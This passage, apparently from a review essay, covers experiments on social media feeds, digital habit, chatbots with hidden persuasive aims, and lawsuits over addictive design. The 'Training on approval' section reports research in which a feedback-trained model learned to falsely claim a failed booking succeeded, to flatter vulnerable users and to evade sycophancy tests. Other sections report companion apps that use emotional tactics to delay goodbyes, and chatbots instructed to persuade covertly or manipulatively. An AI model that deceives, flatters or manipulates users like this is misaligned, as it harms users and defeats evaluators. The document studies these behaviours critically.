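Experiments that change the feed can measure its effect on users without showing how it produces that effect. In the largest of these experiments, the Indian platform that Kalra studied replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts, while 6 million others kept their usual feeds. Over a month, the random feed reduced the time people spent on the platform by 35%. The number of posts they viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212, which suggests that they also spent less time on each post.

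Kalra also tested whether the feed had changed what people wanted, using hostile posts about India's Muslim minority. Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer of these posts but were 18% more likely than users with ordinary feeds to share the ones they saw. Surveys suggested that the most affected users spent more time on other apps. Kalra concludes that tastes are largely fixed, and that people look for the content they like when the feed stops showing it.

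This is evidence against rapid preference shifts, but not against slow ones. The platform personalised these users' feeds before the experiment, so it could have helped form the tastes that Kalra found to be stable. A month of random posts might be too short to undo that influence.

The effect of ranking on use does not seem to wear off quickly. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods. These users spent substantially less time on the platform than users with ranked feeds and were less likely to keep using it, and the differences lasted for months or years. The comparison does not isolate the effect of engagement signals, because the platforms' full ranking systems include more than predicted engagement.

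*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect, possibly because those who had used the algorithmic feed were already following accounts it had shown them, so their chronological feeds kept some of its influence.

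Heavier use could be compulsive, or it could mean that people like the feed better. *For you vs. for everyone*, a study of 88 TikTok users, found signs of both.

In a 2025 study, participants used their ordinary TikTok feed for one week and a less personalised one the next. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and reported more control over their use, but they enjoyed it less. The drop in enjoyment suggests that personalisation had increased liking as well as wanting.

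However, everyone went through the two weeks in the same order, and no comparison group kept the ordinary feed throughout. Filling in daily surveys and sending screenshots of their usage may have led some people to cut down anyway. SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a trial with a comparison group, in which some of the 700 participants turned personalisation off for two weeks while the others used TikTok as normal. In *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, Gao (2025) registered a randomised trial on TikTok's Chinese counterpart that also includes a group who give up the app completely.

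In an earlier Douyin experiment with similar groups, reported in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some people to turn off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin significantly less than the control group, but the second did not. Using a duller feed may weaken a habit more than taking a break does. The recommender's data on the first group's tastes may also have been out of date, so that their feeds were still worse than usual when personalisation came back on.

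All these experiments measure what the operator gains from a feed. A sponsor usually wants people to act on a message, and the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied shows how different that can be. The platform promoted the celebrity videos by adding a constant to their ranking scores:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

Platforms also adjust ranking scores to promote brand-sponsored videos and political messages, according to Luo and colleagues. In this campaign, the boost stopped once a user had received one reminder. With the boost, 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, but late-night use rose instead of falling. A company that paid for the same boost might likewise get plenty of attention for its celebrity but no extra sales.

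### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020 to find out how much of their phone use people would rather avoid. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, a payment for cutting down and a tool for setting time limits.

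| | Payment | Time limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What participants received | $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use, for three weeks | Optional daily limits for each app, which they set themselves |
| Effect during the treatment | 56 minutes less a day (39%) | 22 minutes less a day (16%) over 12 weeks |
| Effect after the payments ended | 19 minutes less a day for three weeks, then 12 minutes less for the next three | Does not apply |
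| Self-reported signs of addiction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Overall wellbeing | Up by 0.09 standard deviations | Up by 0.04 standard deviations, not statistically significant |

The payments had a lasting effect, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. The limits provide evidence of self-control problems. Although nobody paid participants to set limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use, and on average they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People in full control of their use would have little reason to pay for something that blocks their own apps.

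Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment did not measure this number directly. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes, and the rest of the estimate comes from an economic model in which using an app more today makes it more appealing tomorrow. The model relies on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to incentives.

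People also differ widely from this average. In a later brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They note that the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds became so widespread. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect that only offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

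The experiment changed how much people used the apps but not how the apps ranked content, so it cannot show how many of the 48 minutes are due to recommender systems rather than notifications, messages from friends or boredom during lockdown.

### What people click and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. A feed that ranks by engagement relies mainly on revealed preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a feed matches people's stated preferences.

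Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

| Tweets chosen by the algorithm, compared with recent tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
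| --- | --- |
| Whether users wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether users wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |

A difference of 0.06 standard deviations is tiny. If the ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate a tweet chosen by the algorithm higher than a recent one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, they would do so only about 45 times in 100. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. The algorithm was therefore much better at holding people's attention than at finding tweets they said they wanted.

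One explanation is that self-control fails because an angry tweet may catch people's attention before they have decided whether it is worth reading. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues offers only indirect support for this explanation. Participants acted on their stated wishes by limiting their own time on apps and giving up money, but the experiment concerned how long people used apps, not which posts they read.

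The ratings could also be inaccurate. People may judge twenty tweets in a survey differently from how they would while scrolling, or claim to dislike political quarrels because it sounds better. One of Milli and colleagues' results makes the second explanation less likely. When they selected the ten tweets each person rated highest, those tweets showed less hostility towards that person's own side but about as much towards the other side. People trying to sound respectable would presumably have rejected both.

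Clicks and ratings may also reflect different goals. Someone may open a hostile tweet to see what the other side is saying, or to reply, without wanting more tweets like it. In that case the click and the rating are both accurate, but it is a mistake to treat the click as a request for similar tweets.

These explanations lead to different predictions about how people would respond to a tool that holds them to their stated wishes. If the problem is self-control, they should welcome the tool and keep using it. If they misreported their wishes, they should soon abandon it. If they have several goals, they may want to restrict only some topics or times of day. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept their time limits through the final weeks, which fits the self-control explanation best, at least for total use.

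People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems with social media at about $20 billion a year in the United States. They also cite estimates that individual platforms give their American users $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in value beyond what those users pay.

Platforms give users weaker ways to make the content in a feed follow their stated wishes. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* and found that marking videos as "Not Interested" was the most effective way to stop the feed from showing a topic, but the option is hard to find in the app. When accounts stopped signalling a lack of interest, the unwanted topic often dominated their feeds again.

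## Experiments with chatbots that serve someone else's interest

A chatbot writes its own material, whereas a feed can only rank posts and videos that someone has already made. The chatbot can therefore write a sentence for one person at one moment and change its approach after reading the reply. It can also supply rewards that social media users mostly get from each other, such as praise, sympathy and company. An operator can add a sponsor's aim with very little work by writing it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. Users normally don't see this prompt.

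This also makes chatbots easier to study than feeds. Researchers can build a chatbot, give it a hidden aim for half the participants, and compare what the two groups do.

### Training on approval

AI companies have mostly adjusted their chatbots using feedback from paid raters, but feedback from users is free. A user's thumbs-up is an engagement signal, and training on it makes similar answers more likely. People click it when an answer was useful, but also when it agreed with them or praised them. Training treats these clicks the same way, so a model can learn to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy.

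In an invented example, users ask whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. Most prefer an honest warning, but 2% prefer encouragement.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Warns the 98% and encourages the 2% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

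The chatbot scores best if it can recognise the 2% and treat them differently. Doing so raises its score by only about one point in a hundred, but training still favours this behaviour.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this can happen in practice, at least with simulated users. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

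Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model's ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to identify those users from clues in their background and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model.

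Safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so the 2% does not estimate how many real people would do so. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, which supports Gorman and Armstrong's point that a system can exploit a weakness without planning far ahead.

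On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, and that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

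The update had passed OpenAI's checks before launch. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Users like flattery, so asking whether they like a model is a poor way to detect it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The episode involved no sponsor. It also concerned only one update to a model that newer ones have since overtaken, so it doesn't show how much current models flatter users.

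### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye.

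Two of the researchers classified the replies. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one emotional tactic to delay the user. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies). Replies also implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user with questions (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%).

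De Freitas and colleagues infer that the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour, since they appeared after such short conversations. That is plausible, but it does not show that the companies trained their models to use them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters. Character.ai advertises that its users create characters, so the clingy behaviour may come from how someone wrote the character.

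To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to their own chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time until leaving | Further messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| The companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
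| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| The companion demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic delayed people from leaving, but many still wanted to go. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person answered a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many answered only out of politeness. The experiment ended after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether people came back more often.

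Some tactics could drive users away. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The average was 74 out of 100 for the grabbed arm, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the hint about one more thing. The hint, which had held people longest, did not detectably raise the rating above that of the neutral goodbye.

### Recommending a sponsor's book

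A seller needs people to choose its product, which is different from keeping them in a conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read ebooks to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

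| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

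People guessed which books the shop was promoting, and the detection score is the average share of each person's guesses that were correct. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and 14.6% when it was also instructed to hide the persuasion.

Many people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, so the fairest comparison is with the neutral chatbot. This comparison suggests that persuasion changed the choice of about one person in three. When the chatbot hid its aim, that share fell by more than half, to about one in seven.

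After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produced real conviction. The result suggests that people valued the promoted books about as much as others valued their own picks. But persuasion moved demand from one title to another without a detectable rise in the share of people who wanted their book, which would benefit a publisher more than a bookshop.

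People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The models, not the researchers, selected these tactics during each conversation, so the link may not be causal. A causal link would be plausible, though, because the researchers had asked people not to look the books up elsewhere. The chatbot therefore controlled most of what people could find out, like the adversary in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues.

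### Investments, policies and supplements

How well a chatbot persuades also depends on the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first said what they thought of a public policy, how they would divide money between two investment funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. They then read cards that favoured one side or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. One version of the chatbot was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. Another was given only the goal of persuading people and told not to deceive them.

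The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on changing sides cover only people who initially opposed the side the cards or chatbot favoured.

| | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus money on their choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
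| Policy: gave bonus money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot was most effective in finance. When it was instructed to manipulate, the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high as with the cards. In health the ratio was 1.4, and the chatbot without those instructions did no better than the cards.

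Part of this gap arose because the health cards, which contained reviews that supposedly came from focus groups, persuaded more people than the cards on the other subjects. The chatbot also changed fewer minds about health than about finance in absolute terms. Participants found it less knowledgeable, more repetitive and less enjoyable on health, possibly because its safety training made it follow its instructions closely on that subject. The difference therefore doesn't show that people are generally harder to manipulate about their health.

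The results also differed by country, mainly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to act or spend money on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their original view.

Manipulative tactics added little to the chatbots' influence. In the policy conversations, the chatbot instructed to use them did so in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the other version, but the two changed minds at almost the same rate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind now uses such studies to test its Gemini models, but warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

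### Changing political views

The largest chatbot experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. These methods worked by getting models to give more information, but where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

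Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.

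Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a follow-up after about four and a half months, the researchers found no effect on a new decision about donating.

In all these conversations, the participants had agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 3,160 American voters to use an AI assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's assistant began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant throughout and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

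| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The hidden version had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. When the subject came up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise it were no more persuaded than others.

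Velez and colleagues did not count how many people noticed. On average, users of the hidden version were slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less keen to keep using it, though they did not use it detectably less during the experiment. Participants knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive content, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users.

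Hidden persuasion worked much better in the bookshop, probably because people there had asked for a recommendation. A seller can wait for such a request, which gives the chatbot a reason to discuss the product at length. A sponsor with a political aim must either have the chatbot raise the subject or wait for a conversation that most users seldom start. The experiments also differ in that choosing between unfamiliar novels involves no prior commitment, while the assistant in the other experiment was arguing against a view that most of its users already held.

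### Reward, information or trust

A chatbot could influence someone because its praise and company are rewarding, because it supplies facts and arguments, or because the person trusts it to be impartial. None of these experiments measured brain activity, but some collected evidence that helps distinguish between these explanations.

De Freitas and colleagues tested this most directly by asking people how they had felt after the chatbot replied to their goodbye. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint about one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all the tactics. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57. But the analysis attributed only 6 or 7 extra seconds to curiosity, while the hint had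 kept people about 82 seconds longer in the first experiment, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

More curiosity without more enjoyment looks like wanting without liking, and it counts against the idea that people stayed because they enjoyed the chatbot's company. Reward may still have played a part, since getting the answer to a question can be rewarding in itself. People also gave these ratings after the conversation, when they may have been explaining to themselves why they had stayed.

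Evidence on political persuasion suggests that AI persuades more by giving people information than by making them feel good. In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI's messages to the length and speed of a human debater's. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was then no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

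Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A large quantity of apparent information therefore persuaded them, whether or not it was true. Still, the limit made conversations both less enjoyable and less informative, so it did not isolate the effect of either change. A cleaner test would give two groups the same facts in the same number of words and add praise for only one group.

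The evidence on trust is weaker. If people followed the bookshop's chatbot because they thought it was impartial, a warning and "Sponsored" labels should have made them much less likely to choose a sponsored book. The share who did so fell by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, but many people may not have connected the labels with the chatbot's advice. When the researchers explained the whole experiment afterwards, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and barely changed in the search group. In the experiment on basic income, hidden persuasion seemed to work better on people who had trusted the assistant beforehand, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

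## What company documents, court cases and audits show about commercial uses

In the chatbot experiments, researchers knew each chatbot's aim because they had written it into the instructions. Outsiders rarely know as much about a commercial system. The public has learned about companies' aims mostly from US lawsuits, in which plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, and from a few leaks and former employees.

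### What staff wrote about reward and habit

The most direct references to the brain come from Meta. Lawsuits that US states filed in 2023 quote an internal presentation from 2020, "Teen Fundamentals", about what Instagram's product teams could learn from teenagers' biology. Its makers linked good feelings to dopamine and called teenagers "insatiable" for those feelings. They wrote that a teenager's brain delivers "a dopamine hit" whenever the teenager finds something unexpected on Instagram, and that the app's recommendations supply such finds.

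The remark about unexpected finds is close to the theory of reward prediction errors. But the quoted passages apply general neuroscience to the app and mention no brain measurements of its users. They are good evidence that some staff thought recommendations worked through reward and considered this useful for designing the product, but not that the staff were right. Instagram's feed was still targeting by proxy, since it ranked posts by predicted engagement and would have ranked them the same way without the presentation.

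A plaintiffs' filing that became public in November 2025 quotes a Meta researcher telling colleagues that Instagram was "a drug", and the reply "We're basically pushers". One of them speculated in the chat that people were bingeing on Instagram so much that they could no longer feel reward. Research by Gunschera and colleagues did not find the signs of addiction one would expect if that were true. Meta said the filing relied on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions.

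Faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok let reporters read parts of the company's documents in October 2024. TikTok had worked out that a user forms a habit after about 260 videos. Since a clip can be as short as eight seconds, state investigators calculated that this could take under 35 minutes. But the 260th video may have no special effect, since people who like the app from the start will reach 260 videos sooner and are also more likely to keep coming back.

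The same papers describe a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. When TikTok tested it, average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. A project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal, and the company judged the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. These records are better evidence of intent than the talk of drugs and pushers, because they concern a decision about a product. TikTok replied that the lawsuit used misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context.

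There is less material on Snap and YouTube. The plaintiffs quote Snap executives who acknowledged that people with "the Snapchat addiction" had no room for anything else. They also quote YouTube staff who thought that pushing for more frequent daily use did not fit well with the company's work on digital wellbeing.

Several documents concern children under 13, Instagram's minimum age. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes two that lawyers showed to a Los Angeles jury. In one, someone at Meta wrote that to succeed with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". The other reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that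 gave them a bad experience. Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking suggests that people may keep using a product because they want it, even if they don't enjoy it.

The companies' complaint about selective quotation is partly fair. Lawyers pick a few dozen striking lines from a huge number of documents, and readers cannot tell how many colleagues disagreed or whether anyone acted on what was written. Repeated statements by people responsible for a product can prove that a company knew of a risk, and a decision that follows them can prove intent, but neither shows how much the product changed what users did.

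Documents can occasionally help answer that last question when they describe an experiment. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings that Reuters covered in November 2025. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. People who agree to quit Facebook may expect to feel better, which could have influenced their answers. The project also did not separate the effects of Facebook's ranking or of advertising from the effect of using Facebook at all.

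### What the juries decided

US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs challenged the platforms' design, including infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters.

On 25 March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman named Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the total. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

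The jurors found that both companies were negligent in designing or operating their platforms, that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, and that both had acted with malice (Fortune, 2026). They also found that the companies had failed to warn of dangers. The vote was ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America.

A "substantial factor" does not have to be the only cause or the main one. The companies pointed to signs of abuse at home in Kaley's medical records, and to her therapist, who had never noted social media as a factor in her problems. The jury could accept that her home life had harmed her and still find against the companies. The jury did not have to say which feature harmed her, so the verdict doesn't show whether it was the recommender system, the notifications, the beauty filters or some combination. It also did not have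 to decide whether any of these features worked through the brain's reward system, and the case did not concern any sponsor's aims.

The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so the outcome is not final.

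The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The case centred on child predators, and the jury mainly considered whether Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. A company can mislead the public about safety whether or not its feed is habit-forming, so the verdict provides little evidence about reward. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to take measures to protect its youngest users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The far larger sum in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) comes from a separate case about Facebook privacy.

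The largest case over addictive design ended in a settlement before a verdict. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and four of them went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. The eight jurors had only an advisory role, so the judge would have decided the case, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). Within ten days, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It admitted no wrongdoing. The judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

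Meta's settlement over teenagers' use of social media guarantees $12 billion. About $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Some of the terms deal with rewards directly. Meta has to hide counts of likes and reactions from teenagers by default and let them switch to a chronological feed without personalisation. It also has to limit their use at night. The settlement doesn't address infinite scroll.

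Other cases have ended in settlements. A second Los Angeles trial, over features such as endless scrolling and Snapchat's "streaks" of daily messages, ended during jury selection. Meta settled first, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap settled on the next working day, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. More than 1,600 school districts have also filed complaints. Breathitt County in Kentucky, whose case was due for trial first, settled in May. *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) criticises the district's agreement with Google for entrenching the company's products in its schools and releasing Google from responsibility for future harm.

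Such settlements compensate plaintiffs but leave the internal documents largely untested, because nobody has to explain under cross-examination what a message meant or what it led to. The next test may come in Massachusetts, where a judge will hear the state's case against Meta without a jury in May 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*.

### Adverts timed to a bad mood

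In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a leaked 23-page document about what advertisers could do with Facebook's users. Facebook executives in Australia had prepared it for a large bank. The executives wrote that Facebook could tell from young people's activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless", and when they needed a confidence boost. Some of these users were as young as 14.

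Facebook said it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the document was research, based on anonymous and aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target adverts.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, contradicted this before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company could identify when teenagers aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and passed this information to advertisers. One of her examples was a girl who deletes a selfie and then sees an advert for a beauty product. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

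The leaked document shows that Facebook staff described this ability to a potential advertiser, but not that Facebook ever sold adverts on that basis. The public evidence for such sales is mainly Wynn-Williams's word against Meta's. If she is right, the practice would be closer to model-based targeting than an ordinary feed is, because the system would be estimating a person's state and choosing the moment when a product would appeal most. It would be fully model-based only if the system had also learned how that state changes the person's response to rewards. Even then, showing that the targeting worked would require evidence that the girl bought more make-up than she would have on a good day.

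Meta's denial may also be true without settling much. Suppose people who have just deleted a selfie are slightly more likely to buy make-up. An advertising system that receives data on deletions and is trained on purchases can pick up this pattern automatically, without any advertiser asking for insecure teenagers or the software containing a category with that name.

### How a system picks and writes an advert

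Advertisers increasingly leave targeting decisions to the platform. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, a US advocacy group, describes how a marketer sets a single goal, such as a sale, a click or a download. The system then selects who sees the advert and keeps adjusting based on the results.

The companies themselves promote their products with the central claim in Kopp's report. Google tells advertisers that they supply Performance Max with a goal, a budget and some text and pictures, and that any audience they suggest serves only as a hint. In a 2025 interview, Zuckerberg predicted that businesses would soon need to give Meta only an objective and a bank account.

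Meta's help pages also explain how an advert wins a place on someone's screen. Adverts compete in an auction, and the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will produce that result, and ad quality depends partly on whether people hide the advert. In a hypothetical example, a shoe company bids $40 per sale and supplies two versions of an advert with equal quality scores. One explains the cushioned sole, and the other warns that only two pairs are left.

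| | Predicted chance of a sale | Bid × chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna, cushioned sole | 0.5% | $0.20 |
| Anna, two pairs left | 0.3% | $0.12 |
| Ben, cushioned sole | 0.2% | $0.08 |
| Ben, two pairs left | 0.6% | $0.24 |

The system shows Anna the explanation and Ben the scarcity warning. The shoe company never asked to target people who respond to scarcity, and the system works without any information about why Ben does. This is another case of targeting by proxy, based on purchases instead of watch time.

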